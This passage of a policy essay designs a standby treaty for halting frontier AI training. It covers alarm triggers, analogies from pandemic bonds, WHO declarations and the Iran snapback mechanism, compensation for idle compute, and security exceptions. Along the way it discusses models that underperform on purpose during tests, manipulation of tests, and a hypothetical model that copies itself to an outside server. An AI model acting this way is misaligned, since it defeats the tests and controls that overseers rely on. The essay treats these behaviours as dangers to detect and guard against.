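The 5% is invented, and A and B may never agree on the true figure. A single alarm would be right 8% of the time if the yearly chance of danger were 1%, and 69% of the time if it were 20%. But a pause followed by a check is sensible across that range, which makes it easier for a worried government and a sceptical one to sign the same clause.

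### What can spoil the tests

The 81% figure depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. If they use similar questions, or software from the same laboratory, they will often be wrong together. If the second test simply repeated the first one's answer half the time, two positive results would be right only 45% of the time. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the first alarm came from a capability test, people could go through the laboratory's records and interview its staff.

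Models may also behave differently during tests. A model that underperforms when tested could go undetected by both tests, and repeating them would not help. If this cut the share of dangers that a test catches from 90% to 45%, the chance of danger after a negative result would rise from 0.6% to 3.1%. Developers could also deliberately train a model to underperform. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests detecting this by training the model further on the tested task and having automated auditors search the developer's records for signs that it was trained to underperform.

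Even honest testing has limits. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not treat its tests as proof that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help. Righetti recommends starting with a test that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of what amateurs can do with a model's help, and designing cheaper tests from there.

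Developers also have a reason to avoid testing, since a test result could stop their training. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, and the worry that companies may play down risks averaged 1.44. A treaty can reduce this problem by letting the agency set the test dates and treating a missed test as an alarm for that laboratory.

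Who does the testing also matters. Scholefield and colleagues report that a national institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. A's institute would then judge A's models, and B would have to trust its results. A joint team would be better, if A would give it access.

### An automatic trigger that waited for certainty

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged $105 million of similar cover through swaps. The investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a list of conditions, and no official could order or refuse a payout.

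According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to be at least twelve weeks old. It had to have caused at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the Bank, and 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Tests had to have confirmed more than a fifth of the cases, and case numbers had to be growing exponentially.

The WHO learned of the first Covid-19 cases on 31 December 2019. The growth condition was first met for the week beginning 31 March 2020, but the independent firm calculating it also needed the following week's data, so its report was dated 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and all of it had reached them by the end of September. *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of such schemes, reports that critics considered the payout late and insufficient.

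The growth condition caused much of the delay. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that early case counts fluctuate, so the designers may have chosen twelve weeks to let them settle. By the time of the payout, 59 of the poorest countries had reported cases, so signs of a serious crisis had appeared much earlier. Meenan also thinks the bonds might not have paid at all if the reported numbers had followed a slightly different path. He would have started with a simple trigger instead of the very complex one the designers began with.

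The bonds had already failed to pay out during the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. It killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them were in one country, and the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The facility also had a smaller cash fund, which the facility's steering body could spend at its discretion. That fund paid out $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one in the same country. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

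One advantage of the bonds was that investors could not argue their way out of paying once the conditions were met. But this required conditions that were beyond dispute, and harm is easiest to measure after it has happened. If A and B made the halt depend on the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, they would repeat the World Bank's mistake with more at stake. An automatic trigger suits facts that inspectors can establish within hours, such as a model running on a server outside its laboratory.

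### Delegating the alarm to one official

Under the International Health Regulations, a committee of experts advises the WHO's director-general, who decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

The timing of WHO emergency declarations has varied widely. In April 2009 the WHO declared an emergency over swine flu within days of learning how it was spreading. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. In 2014 it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak, when nearly 1,000 people had died. During the later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the emergency committee advised against a declaration three times before the director-general made one in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The criticism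 of 2009 may have contributed to these delays, but there were other reasons, including the fear that a declaration would lead governments to close borders and cut trade.

The WHO's emergency committee was split over Covid-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week and declared an emergency on 30 January, thirty days after the WHO learned of the first cases. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although the committee leaned against it nine to six. So an official with clear power to decide can act when experts disagree, which a body that needs consensus cannot do.

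The WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The director-general may declare one when an infectious disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The "high risk" wording is worth copying because it lets the official act before the harm arrives. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect that September for the states that had not rejected them.

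States can tolerate this much delegation partly because a declaration obliges them to do very little. The director-general's recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. In early 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, and dozens of governments imposed them anyway. A halt has to be binding, so a state would be letting an international official shut down laboratories on which much of its economy and defence may depend. It would probably agree only if the official's order lasted a short time.

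### Making silence mean yes

The nuclear deal with Iran shows how to put the burden of winning a vote on those who oppose a trigger. In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which lifted its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. The United States and its allies expected that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. To prevent this, the drafters created a mechanism that diplomats called snapback. Once a participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed to do so, the sanctions would return automatically, so a veto could only help to restore them.

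The United States was the first to try to restore the UN sanctions on Iran that had been lifted under the nuclear deal. It had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it argued that it could still trigger the sanctions because the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. A month later, Washington announced that the sanctions were back, and almost every government ignored the announcement.

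Britain, France and Germany had better standing when they gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, thirty days after the notice. Iran, Russia and China called the reimposition void, arguing that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

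The mechanism ran on schedule and the veto did not stop it, but Russia and China could still refuse to enforce the result. With only two parties, such a refusal would be more serious, because the halt would collapse if A ignored it. A reversed burden would still help B, since A could no longer lawfully prevent the halt by withholding its vote. A would have to break the treaty openly, and inspectors would notice that its clusters were still running.

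A and B can avoid two of snapback's weaknesses. Their treaty should state whether a party accused of a breach can still invoke the trigger, because that question dominated both disputes. The power to invoke it should last as long as the treaty does. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to use it before then, whatever the state of the talks.

| Case | Who or what decided | Time to act | Main dispute |
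|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic bonds, Covid-19 | A formula | 15 weeks from the first report | Whether the money came too late |
| WHO declaration, Covid-19 | The director-general | 30 days from the first report | Whether the evidence was sufficient a week earlier |
| Snapback, 2025 | Three states' notice, then the lack of a contrary vote | 30 days from the notice | Whether those states could invoke it |
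| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US commerce secretary | About a day from Amazon's warning to the government | Whether there was any danger |

The automatic trigger was the slowest of the four cases and the discretionary one the fastest, though four cases prove little. An automatic trigger is quick only if the drafters choose facts that people can establish quickly. A single government can act in a day if it wants to, but a halt also has to work when one of the governments is unwilling to act.

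### What the AI proposals would do

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause the relevant work whenever a model failed. They would notify the other developers, who would pause too, and everyone would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting stated safety thresholds. The paper considers four versions: voluntary pausing under public pressure, an agreement among developers, one auditor for all of them, and a legal duty. It identifies competition law as a major obstacle, because rival companies that agree to hold back look like a cartel. A treaty would largely avoid this problem, since governments would order the stop by law.

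*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) lists six candidates for the indicator. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and the other for state programmes. Two more concern cyber operations, and the last two are far cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Each is meant to mark a point where a model without costly safeguards could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky chose capabilities that had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

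Karnofsky would pair each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Most of the time, developers would use tests that are easier to run, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval. This suits a pause well because the routine tests can give many false alarms, as long as they miss very little, and the limit eval can then sort out which alarms are real.

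But A and B could not copy the list unchanged into a halt treaty. Karnofsky wanted the capabilities to trigger safeguards, with delay only if the safeguards were not ready. One capability on the list is a dramatic acceleration in finding or exploiting serious software flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is already better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a halt with that trigger might begin the day the treaty is signed. A and B would have to set the thresholds above what models can do in January 2027, or tie them to a capability for which no adequate safeguard exists.

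Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on earlier signs. These include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual jumps in computing power, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. Named development steps would then slow or pause before the dangerous capability arrived. Early signs catch more real dangers but give more false alarms, so they are better suited to starting a short pause than a long halt. The sign based on AI's share of research needs a careful threshold, because AI already does a large and growing share of the work at leading laboratories.

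Drafts that name a decider are vaguer about the threshold. Under Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, the agency may pause a monitored training run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it considers it safe to continue. This is a delegated trigger with no vote, no threshold and no time limit. It may be acceptable for the smaller runs that the article covers, since the draft bans the largest ones. Under the same wording in a standby agreement, the agency could stop the frontier laboratories of both states indefinitely over any capability or behavior it found worrisome. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that also relies on experts' judgment, in this case about whether a risk is "unacceptable".

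The AI Futures Project proposes eventually quantifying that judgment. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit, for instance 1% a month. The group calls this limit enormously high by the standards of aviation, and over a year it would add up to about 11% for each company. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a malicious government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. If A and B relied on such estimates, they could dispute each one.

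The group's other three options are more useful after an alarm has gone off. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would make companies devote, say, 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. The third would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group thinks Washington could impose such measures on American companies now with little preparation. A 30-day pause in which chips keep serving customers would also cost the companies much less than one with the chips idle. The group sees two gaps in such a pause, since companies could stockpile training data in advance and people could keep improving efficiency by hand.

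The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported using "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, to decide on a pause in development (average score 0.93). Support was weaker for using ordinary capability thresholds (0.50), and opinions on that statement were among the most divided in the survey. The average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk estimate should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing the model, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. The experts preferred accredited outside bodies (1.28) to state officials (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model had crossed a threshold.

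These are opinions from 2024 about what companies should do, and the questions may have suggested that thresholds are a good idea. Still, the opinions point to an automatic stop for a few flagrant events and judgment for everything else. Western and Chinese scientists had already drawn up a list of red lines together in March 2024. Inspectors could often confirm whether an AI system had copied or improved itself without explicit human approval, which one red line forbids, but they could only use judgment to decide whether a system had crossed another by acting to "unduly increase its power".

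### A trigger for A and B

A mixed trigger can take the speed of an automatic stop, the judgment of a delegated one and the reversed vote of snapback. A and B might write:

1. Both states shall stop all covered training within 24 hours if the agency confirms an event listed in Annex B. The first entry is a model that has copied itself outside its laboratory without human approval.
2. The head of the agency may order the same stop for a danger that is not on the list, within 72 hours of a report from a state, an inspector or a laboratory's employee, and shall give both states the reasons.
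3. The stop lasts 30 days. By the twentieth day, a panel shall report whether the danger is real, using evidence of a different kind from that which started the stop. The panel has one scientist from each state and three from other countries, and decides by majority.
4. If the panel confirms the danger or fails to report, the stop becomes a halt of six months unless both states vote against it. If the panel finds no danger, the stop ends on the thirtieth day unless both states vote to continue.
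5. If a laboratory misses a test that the agency has scheduled, that laboratory alone shall stop covered training until it has taken the test.

The default in paragraph 4 depends on the panel's findings, so neither state can prevent a halt after the panel has confirmed a danger or prolong one after it has found nothing. Most of the panel's members must come from other countries, because otherwise B's scientist could force a halt, or A's could block a finding, by refusing to agree. The parties should choose the members when they sign, before they know whose laboratory will be investigated.

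In the earlier example, a model in one of A's laboratories copied itself to an outside server with five weeks of training left. Suppose inspectors confirm this on 7 January 2030. If the trigger needed both governments' consent, A could prolong the talks until the run finished on 11 February. Under this trigger, the laboratory freezes the run on 8 January, and B's laboratories stop the same day. The panel reports by 28 January. If it confirms the danger, A can end the halt only if B agrees.

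A's best objection is that B might provoke a stop, for instance by planting a false report or tricking one of A's models into misbehaving. B would have to stop too, so it could not use the month to catch up, but a state that is behind may be glad to see the leader stop. The agency must confirm an event, or give reasons for acting on an unlisted one, which offers some protection. A could also ask for a yearly limit on the stops that one state's reports can trigger, with an exception for events in Annex B.

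B's best objection to delegation is that the head of the agency may hesitate to order a halt. After two false alarms, both governments would be complaining about lost months, and the official might hold back when the third alarm was real. A long, fixed term without reappointment would help. It would also help to publish, when the agreement is signed, an estimate of how many halts will prove unnecessary. If the estimate is two in three, then two unnecessary halts would not show that the official had done anything wrong.

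The agency should be able to revise Annex B and the tests, but the main text should keep the provisions on who decides, the deadlines and the defaults. A and B could also hold a yearly rehearsal in which every frontier laboratory in both countries freezes its largest run for a day and inspectors time how long each laboratory takes to stop.

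## Settling compensation before anyone has to stop

A halt costs money from its first day. When A's laboratory freezes its run on 8 January 2030, B's laboratories stop too, although they did nothing wrong, and the owners of the idle chips still owe rent and interest. If the agreement does not settle who bears these losses, everyone who loses money has a reason to fight the halt in court or in the legislature while the panel is still examining the evidence.

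### Sunk cost, lost profit and lost position

Developers, the owners of chips and data centres, and both states all lose by stopping. Their losses include sunk costs, such as the price of chips that age while idle, and the profit they would have earned from models they can no longer train. A also gives up a lead it expected to widen, and B gives up its chance to overtake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead.

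An auditor can check sunk cost against invoices. Lost profit depends on sales of products that nobody has built, so a company could claim almost any figure. Lost position has no market price, and cash would not restore it.

How much ground a party loses by halting depends on who else halts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up rather than six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that source fades as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap stays the same, so the follower has more reason to complain about its position.

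### Agreeing on a formula when nobody knows the sum

In January 2027, A and B can agree on how to calculate compensation. Any sum written into the agreement would be arbitrary, because nobody can tell yet how many clusters a halt will idle in 2030 or for how long.

Suppose the compensation terms treat a cluster as losing its value evenly over five years. For each month that the halt keeps a listed cluster idle, the owner receives that month's loss of value, but nothing for lost profit. A cluster bought in January 2027 loses 20% of its purchase price each year, so a six-month halt starting in January 2030 would pay its owner 10% of that price. If the halt never ended, the payments would continue until January 2032 and add up to 40% of the price, which is the value the cluster still had when the halt began.

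To settle compensation in advance, negotiators need a list of assets on a baseline date, a depreciation schedule, and a capped fund with a rule on who pays into it. The declarations made for verification will supply most of the list, and inspectors will know which clusters are idle. Kaplow notes in *Transition Policy* (2003) that parties who agree on an amount or a formula in advance may spend less on disputes later.

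### Why a promised refund leads to overbuilding

A promise of compensation changes what people build before any halt begins. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) studies land that a government may take for a public project. It finds that when the decision to take the land does not depend on how the owner has used it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is inefficient. An owner who expects full payment has no reason to avoid building where a road may go.

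Kaplow extends the argument to nearly every change in the law. If a government compensates people for flood losses, they build too much on flood plains, because they keep the gains in dry years while the government covers the flood damage. Kaplow (1986) had already argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than government relief does.

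Suppose a training cluster costs 10 and earns 14 if there is no halt, but nothing if there is one. The chance of a halt is 40%.

| What the treaty offers the owner | Expected return on a cost of 10 | Will the owner build? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | No |
| A refund of the cost | 8.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4 | Yes |
| The lost earnings | 8.4 + 0.4 × 14 = 14 | Yes |
| A refund of the cost, for a premium of 4 | 12.4 − 4 = 8.4 | No |

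Nobody should build this cluster, since on average it returns less than it costs. With a refund, the owner expects to gain 2.4 and the fund expects to pay 4, so together they lose 1.6. Without a refund, the cluster is worth building only if the chance of a halt is below about 29%, but with one, the owner would build unless a halt were certain. Besides wasting money, each extra cluster speeds up the training that the treaty is meant to be able to stop, and gives anyone who cheats more chips to use.

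This has happened in carbon markets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants could earn credits by destroying the greenhouse gases in their waste. Plants in Russia produced more of those gases than ever before once they could sell the credits.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the result for land, arguing that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much owners invest. But in Miceli's model, landowners authorise how much land the government acquires. AI companies would not decide when a halt begins, and other people's taxes would probably pay for much of the fund, so the companies still seem likely to overbuild.

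Paying nothing also leaves some bad incentives. Blume and colleagues found that neither rule is generally efficient when owners' investments can affect the government's decision. A's companies could build so much that no government would dare to idle it all. This is a reason to give the decision to the agency and the panel, which do not answer to those companies' shareholders or workers.

### Drawing the line at signature

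The simplest remedy is to cover only assets that existed when the states signed. The refund then cannot encourage construction after signing, because the expected return on a new cluster falls back to 8.4. Owners might still rush to build before the deadline, which Kaplow warns can happen when a reform exempts existing investments. The list of covered assets should therefore exclude anything a company ordered after the talks became public.

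But this limit makes the offer much less attractive. Suppose A's companies own clusters that cost 100 at signature, and the total doubles every year, reaching 800 by January 2030. The listed clusters are then worth 40 on the five-year schedule, so the promise covers 5% of what the companies have spent. The companies may well lobby against ratification. If B's companies were growing faster from a smaller base, B's negotiators would notice that the promise covered an even smaller share of those companies' spending.

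A and B could let owners buy insurance for later clusters. Kaplow notes that insurance does not distort investment if the premium rises with the amount at risk, and the last row of the table shows this. But the premium also has to match the chance of a halt. If the fund charged 2 instead of 4, the return would be 10.4 and the owner would build. Nobody knows that chance, and a government that wanted more data centres would argue for a low estimate.

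Private insurers would probably not cover losses from a halt. Masur and Nash (2010) describe a gap in the market for insurance against changes in the law. One explanation they examine is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Large companies may not need the insurance anyway. Kaplow stresses that a firm with many shareholders can bear risk almost as if it were indifferent to it, because each shareholder bears only a small part of the loss.

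### What earlier bargains promised and paid

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries the best-designed compensation scheme. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that would cover all "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both had stayed out of the 1987 treaty and joined within two years of the deal.

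A committee with seven members from each group of countries decides what to pay for each project. In July 1995 it also decided not to pay to convert any factory capacity installed after the 25th of that month. Later rounds for other chemicals had their own cut-off dates. The fund has received more than $4 billion in total, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres each year, so it may be a better guide to how compensation for a halt could work than to how much it would cost.

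The 1994 Agreed Framework offered North Korea energy in exchange for freezing its plutonium programme. The United States promised to arrange two nuclear power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The text did not settle who would pay for the reactors, and the main construction contract was not signed until December 1999. The oil came, often late, until the end of 2002, when the United States and its partners stopped it over a suspected uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors. In 2006 it tested its first bomb, and the consortium building the reactors abandoned them about a third complete.

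Ukraine's bargain, also from 1994, worked in instalments. Ukraine would send at least 200 nuclear warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would send back 100 tonnes of uranium fuel for Ukraine's power stations over the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling weapons. The fuel arrived, and the last of about 1,900 strategic warheads left in 1996. To make up for its weaker strategic position, Ukraine got assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 and again in 2022.

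Ecuador set a price for leaving oil in the ground before any country had agreed to pay it. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered not to drill in the ITT block, part of the Yasuní rainforest, if other countries paid half the oil's expected value, or $3.6 billion over thirteen years. A trust fund run by the United Nations Development Programme opened in 2010. By August 2013 it had received about $13 million, and Correa withdrew the offer. Drilling began in 2016.

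Germany did not settle compensation before ordering its nuclear plants to close. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, its parliament set closing dates for plants whose working lives it had extended the year before. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021) notes that the law provided no compensation and that the operator Vattenfall challenged it in two separate proceedings, one of them in the constitutional court. In 2016 that court upheld most of the phase-out but found that it partly violated the right to property, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

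Parliament responded in 2018 with a law offering up to €1 billion, but the companies would not have learned the exact sum until 2023. The court rejected that as inadequate in 2020, World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.428 billion and the companies dropped all their legal claims, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that these included Vattenfall's international arbitration case. About €2.3 billion was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate in their own plants, and the rest was for investments that had lost their value, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. The environment minister said the total was much lower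 than the companies had originally demanded.

| Bargain | Settled before the sacrifice | Left until later | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol fund, 1990 | The duty to meet extra costs, and the first budget | The sum for each project | More than $4 billion so far |
| North Korea, 1994 | Reactors, oil and a target date | Who would pay for the reactors | Oil for eight years, no working reactor |
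| Ukraine, 1994 | The first exchange of fuel for warheads, and border assurances | The total amount of fuel | Fuel delivered, assurances broken |
| Ecuador, 2007 | The price, and later a trust fund | Who would contribute | About $13 million of $3.6 billion |
| Germany, 2011 | Nothing | Everything | About €2.4 billion, agreed after ten years |

The payments that arrived were mostly for things both sides could count, and they came in stages or from a fund with named contributors. Politics also mattered. The ozone fund benefited from cheap substitutes, and the North Korean deal might have collapsed over uranium even if the reactors had been on time. Still, A and B should name the contributors in the treaty and collect the first payments when it takes effect, since few governments will volunteer money during a crisis.

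### Paying with access to computing power

Some proposals would reward members with access to AI instead of cash. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal would let member states use the coalition's computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial work. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Former AI developers would get funded posts in safer research, which would also make it more expensive for a state outside the treaty to hire them. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to chips.

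This may be enough for countries without frontier laboratories, which Scholefield and colleagues expect shared benefits to attract. They also discuss a proposal to restrict trade in AI products with states that an international body has not certified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that once such a system exists, even states that disliked it would join to keep their supply of advanced chips, but that big importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent any limits.

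Access has an advantage over a lump sum because the provider can cut it off if the recipient cheats. But the provider might also cut it off to win an unrelated dispute. The treaty should therefore state which violations end access and let the agency decide whether one has occurred.

A halt would also free many clusters for this work. Suppose the fund pays 6 to rent the cluster in the earlier example during a halt, for medical research worth that much. The expected return rises to 8.4 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.8, so the cluster is worth building without any refund. The rent does not distort the decision to build, because it buys something useful. But access to clusters will not persuade A to sign, since A already has more computing power than anyone else, and B will care more about whether it stays behind.

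### When one side expects to stay second

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the reverse problem, a leading state so confident of winning that it won't join, and suggests that the trailing state could offer it concessions.

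Both arguments can hold in the same case, as an invented example shows. Suppose winning the race is worth 2 to either of two states, A and B, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 30%, and if there is none, A has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to A and 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.28 to B. If a halt that shared the benefits equally were worth 1 to each, A would refuse it, but B could persuade A to accept with a concession worth a little more than 0.12.

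Suppose instead that the halt freezes A's lead permanently, and is worth 1.5 to A and 0.2 to B. This time B refuses. A could pay B 0.1, which would leave A with 1.4 and B with 0.3, both better than racing. Or A could threaten to restrict B's chip supply enough to cut B's chance of winning to 10%. Racing would then be worth only 0.14 to B, less than the 0.2 from the halt, so B would sign without payment.

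The threat looks cheaper for A, but B has to believe that A can carry it out, and American chip controls have already failed to stop Chinese firms from making advanced chips. The threat also depends on A keeping the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington in December 2026 as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of its chip controls. If Washington trades the controls away for something else, it will have much less to threaten with. B will want the treaty to guarantee its supply of permitted chips, because otherwise A could repeat the threat after B had stopped.

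Threats may also confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned of this. Thorbecke would keep the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, which is hard to combine with Salib's advice.

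Generous terms, by contrast, may be unacceptable to the country that has to grant them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two countries agree to pause. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If B will stop only in exchange for the other country's lead, there may be no deal that both would accept.

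Both sides' view of the danger can matter more than any payment. If A and B put the chance of catastrophe at 60% instead of 30%, racing is worth 0.16 to B. The halt is worth 0.2, so B prefers it even though its terms are unequal. A smaller payment may also be enough if second place is not permanent, which depends on how the halt ends.

### Whether developers should get anything

There is a good case for paying developers nothing. Kaplow uses the example of a government that bans a product after learning that it is harmful. If makers expect to bear the loss, they invest less in products that may turn out to be dangerous, which is what the public should want. If the product was dangerous all along, Kaplow argues, it may even be efficient to charge makers for harm they caused before the ban. AI companies could not easily claim that a halt surprised them, since several of their leaders have warned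 of the danger. Compensating every developer would also reward the one whose model set off the halt.

Some developers may gain from a halt. They could go on selling their existing models without paying to train new ones, and no rival could release a better model. Kaplow notes that when a ban applies only to newcomers, existing producers may profit from the protection. A treaty that compensated developers for their losses should in fairness also tax these gains, and the companies might prefer a treaty that did neither.

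The best economic argument for paying compensation rests on what Blume and colleagues call "fiscal illusion". A government that looks only at its own budget may take property too readily when it doesn't have to pay for it. But in January 2030, A is more likely to stop too late than too soon, and a large compensation bill would give its ministers another reason to delay.

The practical arguments for paying are stronger. Companies that expect to lose everything may block ratification, and courts may order compensation anyway. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) protected investments that operators made between December 2010, when the longer working lives became law, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. It reasoned that, under certain conditions, owners may legitimately expect the law to stay as it is. A standby agreement would weaken later claims of this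 kind, since anyone who built a cluster after January 2027 would know that a halt was possible.

A modest refund for listed clusters, based on the depreciation formula and excluding lost profit, is probably worth its cost if it gets the treaty ratified. The laboratory that caused the halt should not receive one. Each state could pay its own companies. The joint fund would then only have to cover the extra costs of states that need help with registries and inspections, as the ozone fund does.

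The treaty should also forbid both states to compensate owners for clusters outside the list, except through insurance cover that the owners have paid for. Without that rule, B could promise its companies refunds to make them build faster, and A would be under pressure to do the same. Even an unspoken promise would do harm, because in the example, owners who saw a 40% chance of a government bailout would expect a return of 8.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 10, enough to break even on a cluster that nobody should build. A and B should each write the formula and the ban on bailouts into domestic law when they ratify, before any company has to stop.

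## Limiting security exceptions and military carve-outs

A refund may satisfy a company's shareholders, but it won't help a defence ministry that wants the model. In January 2030, A's and B's generals will each ask to keep training in case the other side is doing so in secret. A treaty can allow this in two ways. Under an *exception*, the duty to stop applies to military runs, but a state may excuse itself on stated grounds. Under a *carve-out*, the duty never applies to military runs.

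A state that uses a security exception has to invoke it, so other states at least learn that a training run is continuing. It also normally has to show that its reasons fit the clause. Under a military carve-out, the state doesn't have to tell anyone about the run, and a state that objects has to prove that the run is not military.

Exceptions also differ in who decides whether they apply. A *self-judging* exception lets a state decide for itself whether its security excuses it from an obligation. Under any other kind, a court, panel or agency can review that decision. Most of the law on this distinction comes from trade and friendship treaties, where it depends on a few words in the text.

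### "Which it considers necessary"

Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the WTO's rules, lets a member withhold information for security reasons and take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

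The drafters of the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) knew that countries could misuse it. When a Dutch delegate asked in 1947 what the clause covered, an American delegate answered that it could not be so tight that it forbade real security measures, or so broad that countries could use it to hide commercial ones. In 1975, Sweden cited the spirit of the article to justify quotas on imported shoes, arguing that it had to be able to make its own in an emergency.

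The International Court of Justice first distinguished the two kinds of exception in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and imposed a trade embargo. Their 1956 friendship treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. The court noted that this treaty, unlike the GATT, lacked the words "it considers", so judges could decide what was necessary. They found that neither the mining nor the embargo was necessary.

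*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a treaty that let either country refuse legal help if, in its own judgment, helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Djibouti wanted France's file on the death of a French judge, and France refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The court accepted that France had wide discretion but held that it had to use that discretion in good faith. It then found that France had breached a separate article by not giving Djibouti its reasons.

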